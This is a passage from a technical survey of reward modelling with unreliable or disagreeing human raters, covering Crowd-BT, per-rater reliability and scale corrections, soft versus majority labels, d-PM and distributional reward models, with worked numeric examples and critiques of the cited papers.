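| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
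| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

Most raters in the last row are contrarian. Starting from the assumption that every rater is perfect, Crowd-BT gets nearly the whole ranking backwards and does worse than the plain model. Five pairs with known answers are enough to reverse the ranking.

The gain on real judgements was smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two passages was harder to read, and compared the resulting rankings with the documents' official grade levels. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, against 68.2% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting did worst, at 66.9%, which is another reason to be cautious about doing so.

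They also built a Bayesian version, with a normal prior on each reward and a Beta prior on each η. It can choose which rater to ask about which pair by selecting the judgement expected to change these distributions most, measured by the KL divergence between the distributions after and before the judgement. A weight on the η part of this divergence controls how much effort goes into testing raters. On the reading data, this approach reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labelling cost.

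Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a different formula, in which a coefficient between −1 and 1 multiplies the reward gap:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k_j\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

This is the choice model of Jeon and colleagues with a separate *k* for each rater. The two formulas describe different kinds of mistake. When the gap is 1.39, a rater with η = 0.9 and one with *k* = 0.75 both pick the better reply 74% of the time. At a gap of 4, the first is right 89% of the time and the second 95%. As the gap grows further, the first rater's accuracy levels off at 90%, as it would for someone who sometimes clicks the wrong button. The second rater's accuracy approaches 100%, as it would for someone who only struggles with close calls.

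The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each rater's coefficient, *k*, and estimating the rewards. With the rewards fixed, a rater's coefficient depends on how often, and by how much, their chosen replies have the higher reward. For example, a rater who picks the lower-reward reply in seven out of ten pairs, each with a reward gap of 1, has a best-fitting *k* of −0.85. With the coefficients fixed, the procedure finds the rewards by solving a set of linear equations.

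On 250,249 judgements about which of two people in photographs was older, the new method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly and the plain Bradley–Terry model 79.0%. The dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed on obvious pairs, which left little to correct. On a slightly smaller version of the reading data, Crowd-BT ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly, the new method 69.6% and the plain model 68.0%. The case for modelling reliability is stronger when the data are bad. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the photograph data, until spammers made up 44% of raters, the methods that modelled reliability lost much less accuracy than those that did not.

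### Why most raters must be reliable

Every model of this kind that allows negative reliability has two solutions, as in the three-rater example, because reversing the sign of every reward and every coefficient *k* leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. No amount of data can determine which solution is right, so the model needs an added assumption, usually that most raters are reliable.

The wrong choice is especially harmful in reinforcement learning, because the agent then learns to do the opposite of what people wanted. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study this problem with a neural reward model and one trust coefficient per rater. During training, a coefficient tends to rise if the rater's choices match the model's current rewards, fall below zero if they contradict those rewards, and drift towards zero if they are unrelated to them. In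 synthetic tests where most raters were reliable, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues also describe several methods that use reliability estimates in language-model training. One of these, RE-PO (2026), uses an EM-style procedure to estimate how reliable each rater is and whether each judgement is correct, and weights the training updates accordingly.

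### Consistent dissenters

All these models measure reliability by agreement with a shared reward. If there is no shared reward, a rater with different preferences looks the same as a rater who makes mistakes.

Suppose 100 raters compare many pairs, each with one gentle reply and one blunt reply. Eighty raters always choose the gentle reply and 20 always choose the blunt one. The pooled Bradley–Terry model gives the gentle replies an advantage of 1.39, which reflects the 80/20 split. Crowd-BT can fit the data perfectly by setting η to 1 for the 80 and to 0 for the 20. It then treats the minority's choices as evidence for the gentle replies, whereas a majority vote on each pair only discards those choices. Without regularisation, the reward gap grows without limit under both methods.

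Few people disagree with the majority about everything, so a milder case is more realistic. Suppose a minority of raters agrees with everyone else on the four-fifths of pairs where one reply is plainly better, and disagrees on the rest. The model might give these raters η = 0.8 and the others η = 0.95. Now suppose three raters from the minority and two from the majority judge one of the disputed pairs. If we treat η as the chance of being right, the odds favour the majority raters' choice by 19²/4³, or about 5.6 to 1. That is the right result if the pair has a correct answer. If it does not, the minority has lost on one of the few pairs where it had more votes, because it disagreed with the majority on other disputed pairs.

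Liu and colleagues raise a related objection to using a single reliability number, which is that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. Some newer models let reliability vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background. This helps when a rater knows medicine but not law, but a separate coefficient for prompts like the one with the gentle and blunt replies would still classify the 20 raters as unreliable.

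The two real datasets behind these results, on age and reading level, both have known correct answers. They show that reliability models can recover such answers, but they are not evidence about questions of taste.

Estimated weights can also help a developer find a minority of raters with different preferences. In *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), simulated raters judged the movements of a simulated one-legged robot. Eleven wanted it to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. The method computes each rater's weight from the pattern of agreement between raters, and early in training the two groups' weights had opposite signs. In a larger crowd, split 110 to 40, a clustering algorithm found the two groups without needing the number of groups in advance. Combining the judgements within each group then gave results that matched what the group wanted at least 99% of the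 time.

Later in training, the groups became impossible to tell apart. The robot had learned to run and jump at the same time, so both groups preferred the same movements. A developer who collects judgements only on outputs like these would think that all the raters had the same preferences.

Chhan and colleagues took their weighting method from work on "cartels", small groups that try to steer a crowd away from the truth, and redefined a cartel as a minority that consistently disagrees. The basic method uses the weights directly in the combined judgement, so it reverses the votes of a minority with negative weights. Because the mathematics is the same in both cases, telling a minority from a cartel takes other evidence, such as questions with known answers.

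### A consensus with personal deviations

Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, object that reliability models treat disagreement as error when much of it comes from personal preferences for particular items. Their model, crowdGPPL, gives each rater a separate utility for each item. The utility of item *a* for rater *j* is

$$f_j(a) = t(a) + \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_{jc}\,v_c(a)$$

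Here *t*(*a*) is the consensus utility, which all raters share. Each *v_c* is a pattern of taste, such as a ranking of science fiction novels, and *w_jc* is how strongly rater *j* shares it.

Suppose the consensus scores a gentle reply 1 and a blunt reply 0, and a single taste pattern scores them −1 and 1. A rater with a weight of 0 on that pattern prefers the gentle reply by 1. A rater with a weight of 1 values the gentle reply at 1 − 1 = 0 and the blunt reply at 0 + 1 = 1, so prefers the blunt one. If this rater keeps choosing blunt replies, crowdGPPL can fit the choices by raising the rater's weight, without changing the consensus. Crowd-BT could fit them only by lowering the rater's η.

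Writing the utilities this way is a form of matrix factorisation, which replaces a large table with the product of two narrow ones. With 5,000 raters, 100 items and 20 taste patterns, the full table has 500,000 entries, while the factors and the consensus have about 102,000. This reduction is possible because people's tastes overlap, so one rater's choices help to predict those of others with similar weights.

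The consensus, the patterns and the weights all have Gaussian process priors. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. If two replies have similar wording, a judgement about one shifts the estimate for the other, so the model can make predictions about replies that nobody has judged. The priors also pull the taste patterns towards zero, so patterns that the data do not support shrink away, and the developer only has to choose a large enough *C*.

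Standard approximations to the posterior of a Gaussian process take time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Simpson and Gurevych instead search for a simpler distribution *q* close to the posterior, using the identity

$$\ln P(y) = \mathcal{L}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}\big)$$

where *y* stands for the observed judgements. The left-hand side does not depend on *q*, so raising 𝓛, which they can estimate, must lower the KL divergence, which they cannot compute directly. Two shortcuts keep each step cheap. A fixed number of representative items stands in for the full set, and each update uses a random batch of judgements. In the larger of their two real-data experiments they used 500 representative items and batches of 200. The cost of an update then stays the same however large the dataset is.

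The first experiment used people's rankings of types of sushi. The figures are the share of new pairs on which each method predicted a person's choice:

| Method | 100 people, 5 pairs each | 100 people, 20 pairs each | 5,000 people, 10 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function for everyone | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| A separate model for each person | 67% | 83% | 75% |
| crowdGPPL | 71% | 84% | 76% |

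Four times as much data per person did not improve the pooled model, as one would expect if the disagreement comes from differences in taste, which do not average out. The separate models caught up once each person had supplied 20 pairs, so sharing information matters most when data are scarce. However, the pairs came from each person's own complete ranking, so nobody in this dataset contradicted themselves, and real comparisons would be noisier.

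The second experiment was closer to language-model training. More than 1,400 crowd workers judged which of two arguments from online debates was more convincing, and the models had to make predictions about arguments for a side of a debate that was not in their training data.

| Method | Predicting the consensus | Predicting individual workers |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT followed by a Gaussian process | 75% | 69% |
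| One utility function for everyone | 77% | 71% |
| crowdGPPL | 79% | 72% |

Simpson and Gurevych conclude that modelling personal preferences also improves the estimate of the consensus. The gains are small, and crowdGPPL's predicted probabilities were slightly worse than those of the pooled model. Crowd-BT came last even at predicting the consensus, but its reliability parameter may not be the only cause. It cannot use the text of an argument, so the researchers had to train a second model on its output.

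CrowdGPPL also does not specify what a system should do with the deviations it finds. Its consensus is still one number per reply and does not give the share of people who would accept that reply. A later method, d-PM, estimates that share.

### Different uses of the same scale

Two raters can agree about which reply is better and still give it different scores. One never goes below 60 out of 100, and another spreads scores over the whole range. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after training, without changing the reward model. The method fits a line for each rater *j* from the model's reward *r* to the score *s* that the rater gave:

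$$s = a_j\, r + b_j + \text{error}$$

The slope *a_j* is how many points the rater adds for each unit of reward, and the offset *b_j* is the rater's score for a reply with zero reward. If one rater has a slope of 9 and an offset of 50, and another has a slope of 5 and an offset of 60, they give similar scores, 68 and 70, to a reply with a reward of 2. Their scores for a reply with a reward of −2 are further apart, at 32 and 50.

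A separate line for each rater would need many ratings per person, since a slope based on six ratings is mostly noise. One line for everyone ignores real differences. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the rater's own slope and the population's:

$$\hat{a}_j = \omega_j\, a_j^{\text{own}} + (1 - \omega_j)\, a^{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

τ² is the variance of true slopes across raters, and *V_j* is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate, which shrinks as the rater supplies more ratings. Suppose τ² = 4 and *V* = 12, the rater's own slope is 9 and the population slope is 5. Then ω = 4/16 = 0.25, and the result is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 5 = 6. With four times as many ratings, *V* falls to 3, ω rises to 0.57, and the estimate moves to 7.3.

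This is Bayes' rule with a normal prior, centred on 5 with variance 4, and an observation of 9 with variance 12. It is called "empirical Bayes" because the prior comes from the data. If the fitted slopes have a variance of 16 across raters and sampling error accounts for 12 of that on average, the remaining 4 is the estimate of τ². If sampling error accounts for all of the variance, the estimate is zero and every rater gets the population slope. The offsets go through the same procedure separately.

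### The test on PRISM

Raj's main test uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held conversations with various language models and scored the replies from 0 to 100. Each person has a permanent identifier, which many preference datasets lack. Some of the judgements have a right answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one reply names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater preferred the second. But someone who scores every reply 15 points lower than other people do is using the scale differently, which is not a mistake about a right answer.

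The test covered 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each. Raj fitted the lines on part of each person's ratings and predicted the rest:

| Method | Error (root mean square, in points) |
|---|---|
| No line for converting rewards to scores | 27.13 |
| One line for the population | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage lowered the error by 8.6% compared with the population line, and beat the separate lines for 77% of raters. The reduction was 7.6% on each person's later ratings and 5.9% on conversations left out of the fit. P-GenRM, which groups users around learned prototypes, did better on those conversations, with a reduction of 8.1%. On a dataset of harm ratings, the reduction from shrinkage was 9.7%.

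The errors are still large, at 23 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the improvement comes from the offsets, which reflect that some people give higher scores than others. Shrinking the offsets alone gave a 7.5% improvement, and the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information. Only the last percentage point or so comes from differences in how strongly people respond to quality.

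The method needs about five ratings per rater to beat the population line, and with around three it does worse. It also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. On MultiPref, where people express preferences on a five-point scale, a formula predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. The same formula had predicted the gains on four other datasets to within 0.2 percentage points.

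### Why pair accuracy cannot change

If a rater's line has a positive slope, the corrected scores rank replies in the same order as the original rewards. Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM, where pair accuracy was 68.34% both with the population line and with shrinkage. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this did not change the measured accuracy.

Raj proposes treating differences in scale use as a form of pluralism. This form is limited because the method cannot represent someone who prefers B when the reward model prefers A. In the 80/20 example, all 100 raters would get a line that ranks A above B. The 20 who prefer B would appear only as raters with unusually flat slopes or large errors, unless their data were strong enough to push a slope below zero.

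The correction changes the size of the gaps between scores, which affects reinforcement learning. An offset doesn't change the best policy because it adds the same amount to every reply's reward. Multiplying all rewards by a slope *a* has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty coefficient β by *a*. In a small test of reinforcement learning on PRISM, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence from the reference policy reached 1.0, while training on the corrected reward remained stable. The test used only one policy and one reward model, and part of the benefit could come from a smaller reward scale, which acts like a stronger KL penalty.

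Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new policies on the relabelled pairs. This raised accuracy on pairs from new users by 8.8 percentage points for one language model, in a single run, and by 12.9 points for another, averaged over seven runs. The proof does not cover this case, because relabelling changes the training data.

### Where the correction fails

The method did not work with every base model. Raj trained reward models to predict how coherent a reply was and then applied the same shrinkage. The error rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. Mistral-Small-22B, a third model from the same broad family, showed no clear effect, and Phi-3-medium improved by 42%. In both failures, the trained models gave nearly the same score to every reply, which leaves little variation to fit a line to. Raj treats this as a warning sign, not a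 proven cause. When the same base models were trained to predict verbosity instead, the error on coherence fell by more than 40% in all four cases.

These tests provide little evidence about human raters, because the dataset does not identify them and Raj used its five quality attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as stand-ins. With real raters, on PRISM and on the harm ratings, the method reduced error for all three reward models tested, including a small Llama model.

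On PRISM, demographic groups would not work as a substitute for rater identifiers. Raj compared the fitted lines with six characteristics: age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. After a correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Similarly, Simpson and Gurevych found that adding age group, gender and region usually made predictions of sushi preferences slightly worse. The PRISM result concerns only how people use a scale, so demographic groups may still differ in which replies they want.

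### Who loses from shrinkage

Raj reports that shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. In the worked example, where ω = 0.25 and *V* = 12, a rater whose true slope differs from the population's by *d* has an expected squared error of 0.75 + 0.56*d*² after shrinkage, compared with 12 for a separate fit. Shrinkage is therefore better when *d* is below about 4.5. True slopes in the example have a standard deviation of 2, so roughly 2.5% of raters lie further out than that, and shrinkage increases their expected error because it removes more real difference than noise.

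The weight ω on a rater's own deviation depends on how many ratings that rater gives, so recruiting more similar raters barely helps. With the variances that Raj estimated on PRISM, the estimated offset keeps about 56% of a rater's own deviation after six ratings and about 97% after 144. If people from under-represented groups tend to give fewer ratings each, their estimates move furthest towards everyone else's. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters separately whenever a decision depends on unusual views.

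Shrinking estimates towards the population mean is also a modelling choice. If most raters have slopes near 5, the estimates for a group of raters who all have a slope of 9 will be pulled towards 5, even though the group's members agree with one another. Personalised latent-variable reward models infer a rater's group or tastes from their judgements, so they can draw on the most similar raters instead.

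## Estimating what share of people would accept a reply

If 80% of people prefer reply A to reply B, we still don't know how many would accept A. Everyone might find both replies acceptable, or one person in five might find A offensive. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that earlier research leaves open what pooled judgements measure when a prompt has several acceptable replies. Raters could instead judge one reply at a time, and the developer could estimate the share of people who would accept it. With hundreds of raters per reply, the developer could estimate this share by counting. But most datasets have only a few raters per reply, so a trained model has to predict the share from the text, as a reward model predicts scores.

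### Majority, soft and individual labels

Suppose two of three raters accept a reply. A developer can train on the majority label, which is 1, on a soft label of 0.67, or on the three labels separately. Majority labels are the more common choice, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a survey of social choice methods for AI. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy

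$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

where *p* is the label and *q* is the model's predicted probability that a reply is acceptable. The loss is lowest when *q* = *p*, so majority labels push the prediction towards 1 and soft labels push it towards 0.67. Training on the three labels separately also leads to 0.67, because the average of the three losses is the soft-label loss.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared majority and soft labels on three classification tasks. They measured the KL divergence between the raters' answers and the model's predictions, where lower is better:

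| Task | Raters per item | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness of a text | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Objects in ambiguous photographs | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Singh and colleagues give the average reduction in KL divergence as 32%, but the reductions calculated from their figures are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%. Soft labels still matched the raters more closely on all three tasks, without a significant loss of accuracy on any of them.

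With few raters, individual labels may work better than soft ones. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on five votes per photograph and tested them against the full set of votes. Showing the model one vote at a time gave an error of 0.565, versus 0.586 for soft labels. The gain was larger where the five votes were less representative of the full set. When the models trained on all the votes, both methods had an error of about 0.5, while majority labels gave a much higher error of 0.73.

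Predicting where people will disagree is harder. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested models on Arabic comments that several people had labelled for sexism. Soft labels and individual labels changed which comments the models got right more than they improved the overall match with the raters. The soft-label models were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency model at telling contested comments from unanimous ones.

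### How d-PM computes its targets

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, object that a single outlier can distort a soft label that comes from only a few people. Their method, d-PM (preference modelling with disagreement), tries to infer a "universal preference" that covers everyone from the labels of two to four raters. A preference model reads a text and its context and outputs a probability for each of two classes, acceptable and unacceptable. Each training step works as follows:

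1. The labels on each text become a prior over the two classes. If two of three raters accept the text, the prior is 2/3 for acceptable and 1/3 for unacceptable.
2. The preference model outputs its own probabilities for every text in a batch. These serve as a variational (approximate) posterior.
3. For each text and class, the method multiplies the prior by the model's output and divides by the batch total of the outputs for that class. It then rescales the two results to add up to 1, which gives the target.
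4. An update to the model's parameters reduces the KL divergence of the outputs from the targets.

In symbols, if *p_i*(ℓ) is the prior of text *i* for class ℓ and *q_i*(ℓ) is the model's output, the target is

$$r_i(\ell) \propto p_i(\ell)\,\frac{q_i(\ell)}{\sum_j q_j(\ell)}$$

Suppose a batch contains two texts. Two of three raters accepted the first, and one of two accepted the second. The model outputs 0.8 and 0.4 for "acceptable", so its outputs across the batch sum to 1.2 for acceptable and 0.8 for unacceptable.

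| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for acceptable | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Model's output for acceptable | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Acceptable: prior × output ÷ 1.2 | 0.444 | 0.167 |
| Unacceptable: prior × output ÷ 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.375 |
| Target for acceptable | 0.84 | 0.31 |

The calculation is simpler in odds. The target odds are the model's odds times the label odds, divided by the model's odds for the batch as a whole. For the first text this gives 4 × 2 / 1.5 = 5.3, or a probability of 0.84. The target is therefore higher than the model's estimate when the odds from the text's raters are above the batch odds, and lower when they are below.

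Wang and colleagues took this procedure from Rolf, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Label Uncertainty with Implicit Posterior Models*. It assumes that every text *s_i* comes from a hidden class, and that each class has its own probability distribution over texts, given the context *c_i*. Training minimises the free energy, an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the texts:

$$F = -\sum_i \sum_\ell q_i(\ell) \ln \frac{p(s_i \mid c_i, \ell)\,p_i(\ell)}{q_i(\ell)} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, r_i) - \sum_i \ln p(s_i \mid c_i)$$

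The method gives probability only to texts in the dataset, so nobody has to build a model that writes acceptable and unacceptable texts. The values that minimise *F* are each text's output divided by the total for its class. The division in step 3 comes from this result, with the batch standing in for the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues print the free energy with a sign error. Their version equals minus the KL divergence, so minimising it would drive the outputs away from the targets. The training objective they use has the right sign.

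### Why the labels are the prior

Bayesian models of preferences usually treat the raters' labels as data, but d-PM uses the labels as the prior and the text as the data. This makes sense for the problems Rolf and colleagues had in mind, in which labels are vague hints about a definite answer. In one of their tests, each image of a handwritten digit was labelled only with a digit that it was not. The prior was spread evenly over the other nine digits, and the trained network still found the right one 97% of the time. Their aim was to resolve the uncertainty in the labels, which is possible when every image has a right answer.

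With preferences, this choice of prior ignores the number of raters. Two acceptances out of three and 200 out of 300 both give a prior of 2/3. If we instead treat the labels as data and start with every population share equally plausible, the estimates are 0.60 and 0.67, and the second is much more certain. Unanimous labels are a bigger problem. If a text has two raters and both accept it, the prior and the target are both 1, whatever the model outputs, whereas treating the labels as data would give 0.75. Raters agreed on about 65% of the texts in the emotional-support data, so d-PM cannot soften the labels on most of that dataset.

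The targets also tend to move away from the observed shares. In the two-text example, if the model matches its targets of 0.84 and 0.31, the next targets are 0.89 and 0.25, and later targets continue towards 1 and 0. The free energy is 1.10 when the model is certain that the first text is acceptable and the second is not, and 1.36 when its outputs equal the labelled shares. Rolf and colleagues explain that the objective favours predictions that are confident for each item but varied across the dataset. It therefore does not favour an output of 2/3 for a text that two-thirds of people accept. A real network may still stop well short of certainty, because it uses the same parameters for every text and training time is limited.

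The predictions in d-PM sharpen because the target contains the model's own output, not because of the direction of the KL divergence. Singh and colleagues mistakenly write that a divergence with the model's output first, as in d-PM, is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common answer. If raters split 60%, 30% and 10%, the divergence is zero when the model matches that split and 0.51 when it puts all its probability on the first answer.

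A d-PM score is therefore closer to a degree of confidence that a text is in the acceptable class than to an estimate of what share of people would accept it. The method assumes mathematically that each text has one true class and that the labels are uncertain evidence about it, although Wang and colleagues present the method as a way to respect disagreement.

### Training the generator by ranking

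The preference scores then train a second model, the generator, which writes the replies. For each prompt, the generator produces several candidates (ten for emotional support and five for moral rules), and d-PM ranks them from best to worst. The ranking loss compares every pair:

$$L = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; P_j - P_i + \lambda\,(j-i)\big)$$

*P_i* is the length-adjusted log-probability that the generator gives to the candidate ranked *i*, and λ sets the margin. The ranking term of the loss is zero if each candidate is more probable than those ranked below it, by a margin that grows with the difference in rank. Suppose λ = 0.1 and *P_1*, *P_2* and *P_3* are −1.2, −1.0 and −1.5. The second candidate is more probable than the first, which adds −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 to the loss. The other two pairs have the required margins and add nothing. A second term keeps human-written replies probable,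 so that the generator does not lose its ability to write.

Only the order of the scores matters. Two candidates that score 0.95 and 0.51 have the same effect as a pair scoring 0.52 and 0.51. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a reply that helps only 20% of people may deserve a score close to 0 instead of 0.2, and with ranking, nobody has to choose between the two. Ranking also makes overconfident scores harmless as long as the order is right. But the generator learns nothing about how large a minority would reject a reply.

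### Results on emotional support and moral rules

The first task was to reply to someone in distress. The preference labels came from the dataset in *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums* (Welivita and Pu, 2022). Experts had assigned each supporter's reply to one of 15 categories from a counselling method. Wang and colleagues counted four categories as unacceptable (confronting, directing, warning, and advising without permission) and the other 11 as acceptable.

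They compared d-PM with preference models trained on majority labels, soft labels and unaggregated individual labels. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of a reply's words that also appear in a human-written reply, and CIDEr is a similar measure that gives more weight to distinctive phrases. These are the results for the strongest of three generators:

| Preference model | BLEU-1 | CIDEr | Human rating, overall | Human rating, consensus |
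|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.36 | 30.69 | 2.598 | 2.693 |
| Majority labels | 19.10 | 30.15 | 2.598 | 2.763 |
| Soft labels | 19.30 | 30.75 | 2.568 | 2.747 |
| Unaggregated labels | 21.58 | 28.58 | not rated | not rated |
| d-PM | 21.59 | 32.65 | 2.637 | 2.783 |

For the consensus rating, people estimated how many others a reply would help, on a scale from 1 (nobody) to 5 (everyone). d-PM raised the average by 0.09 over the original generator, but by only 0.02 over majority labels. Three people rated each of 100 replies. If individual ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.08. The gain over the original generator is then only about one standard error, and the gain over majority labels could easily be chance. A rating of 2 means 5–25% of people and 3 means about half, so the average reply still falls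 below the level labelled "controversial".

The automatic measures favour d-PM more clearly, but they measure similarity to a reference reply, not broad acceptance. They also vary for reasons unrelated to disagreement. The soft-label and unaggregated models have the same ideal output for each text, yet their BLEU-1 scores differ by 2.3 points, more than d-PM's gain of 1.2 over the original generator. Wang and colleagues report that the unaggregated model's scores were too close together to rank the candidates sensibly, so some of d-PM's advantage may come from spreading scores apart, whether or not those scores are accurate.

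The second task was to write the moral rule behind a chatbot's answer, using data from *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022). Annotators in the United States wrote such rules and then guessed what percentage of people worldwide would agree with them. Each label is thus one person's guess, and Wang and colleagues made it less precise by picking a random percentage within the band that the annotator chose. The average consensus rating rose from 2.428 for the original generator to 2.502 with soft labels and 2.555 with d-PM. The d-PM gain of 0.13 is larger than on the first task, but this rating is also a guess about what other people think.

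All the models were small. The preference model was a version of BERT in which most parameters stayed fixed, and the largest generator for moral rules, BART-large, has about 400 million parameters. The results may not carry over to much larger models that already write inoffensive replies.

Wang and colleagues also argue that their ranking loss works better than reinforcement learning, but the comparison is weak. In the main text, reinforcement learning scores 11.75 on BLEU-1 for emotional support, against 21.59 for the ranking loss. In the appendix, it scores 21.58, and its row of results is identical to the row for unaggregated labels, so at least one of its two scores is wrong. They also stopped reinforcement learning after 2,400 steps, when its loss was still high, and kept its settings close to those chosen for the ranking loss. On moral rules, reinforcement learning beat the ranking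 loss on every quality measure in four of nine settings. They attribute this to stock phrases such as "it is wrong to", which overlap with the reference rules even when the rest of the sentence is irrelevant.

### Minorities and the least controversial reply

Wang and colleagues argue that majority voting risks producing controversial replies, and that a system should look for replies that people in every group can accept. Suppose a population has 80 secular and 20 religious people. Reply A is acceptable to all the secular people but none of the religious people, while reply C is acceptable to 95 people across both groups. Majority voting labels both replies acceptable and doesn't distinguish between them. Accurate estimates of the share of people who accept each reply would rank C (95%) above A (80%), which helps the religious group.

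One of their examples supports this argument. A user asks whether it is weird not to want a family or a career, and the chatbot answers that it isn't. The soft-label model produced the rule "It is good to have a family", and the d-PM model "It is okay not to want a family or a career". Raters thought far more people would agree with the second rule, which is also kinder to people with an unusual preference.

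But the ranking never favours a reply that only the minority wants. If reply B is acceptable to the 20 religious people and nobody else, it ranks below A and far below C. Yet B might help a grieving religious person much more than C, a general expression of sympathy that hardly anyone minds. The ranking protects the religious group from replies they would reject only if a widely accepted reply like C is among the candidates. Without C, A wins, even though nobody in the religious group accepts it.

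The labels limit the protection further. In the emotional-support data, the disagreement is among experts over which counselling category a reply belongs to, and some of it is probably error. The people seeking help did not rate the replies. The labels cannot represent the minority who want to be told plainly what to do, because a direct instruction is labelled unacceptable whoever receives it.

### The Distributional Preference Reward Model

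Two classes cannot separate a reply that people find merely adequate from one they find excellent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, use six categories and predict the share of people who would choose each one. They set the reward for each category by hand:

| | Helpful | Neutral | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
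| Harmful | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |

A "Bayesian updater" adds new judgements. If *n* people have judged a reply and a fraction *l* chose a certain category, the fraction after one more judgement is

$$l' = \frac{n\,l + v}{n+1}$$

where *v* is 1 if the new person chose that category and 0 otherwise. If three of four people called a reply helpful and harmless and a fifth agrees, the share rises from 0.75 to 0.8. This is a running average. It equals the mean of a Bayesian posterior in which the earlier judgements serve as the prior, but it does not record how uncertain the share is. Li and colleagues also intend it for people who change their minds, and for this it works slowly, because the old judgements keep their full weight. If 100 people chose one category and the next 25 all choose another, the first category still has 80%.

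The reward model learns to predict these shares with an optimal-transport loss, which measures how much probability must move between categories to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one. Each move is weighted by the difference in reward between the two categories, and the loss is the smallest possible total. Suppose 90% of people find a reply helpful and harmless and 10% find it neutral and harmless. A model that puts the 10% in "not helpful, harmless" has a loss of 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and a model that puts it in "not helpful, harmful" has a loss of 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. Cross-entropy would treat the two mistakes as equally bad. However, the optimal-transport loss cannot distinguish people who find a reply unhelpful but harmless from people who find it helpful but harmful, because both categories have a reward of −1.

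For reinforcement learning, the method multiplies each predicted share by a hand-set reward and adds up the results, with the usual KL penalty on the policy. The total doesn't show how much people disagree, and how much a minority's objection counts depends on the rewards. If 80% of people find a reply helpful and harmless and 20% find it unhelpful but harmless, its reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A reply that everyone finds neutral and harmless gets 0.5. The method therefore ranks the divisive reply higher, whereas ranking by acceptance would put the neutral one first if "neutral" counts as acceptable. If the 20% find the first reply unhelpful and harmful instead, its reward drops to 0.2 and the neutral reply ranks higher.

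Li and colleagues had no large set of real judgements, so they simulated them with a commercial language model. The model first estimated how a wide range of people would divide over each reply, then judged the replies in roles such as a strict scientist, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist. The updater added these judgements to the first estimate. The simulated raters may reflect stereotypes about such people more than their actual preferences, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting distributions are biased.

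They trained language models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. In a test on prompts from a different dataset, human judges chose the best of five replies, each from a different version of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Share of human choices |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 13.6% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 17.0% |
| Distributional model, cross-entropy loss | 17.8% |
| Distributional model, Wasserstein loss | 21.9% |
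| Distributional model, optimal-transport loss | 29.7% |

The full method did clearly best, and it also won with each simulated judge. Predicting a distribution helped little by itself, since the cross-entropy version barely beat the Bradley–Terry model. The gap between the last two rows is harder to explain, because the Wasserstein distance is a form of optimal transport. The human judges picked which reply was better, so their choices do not show whether the predicted shares match those of any real population.

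## Inferring groups and individual tastes, then reducing them to one reward

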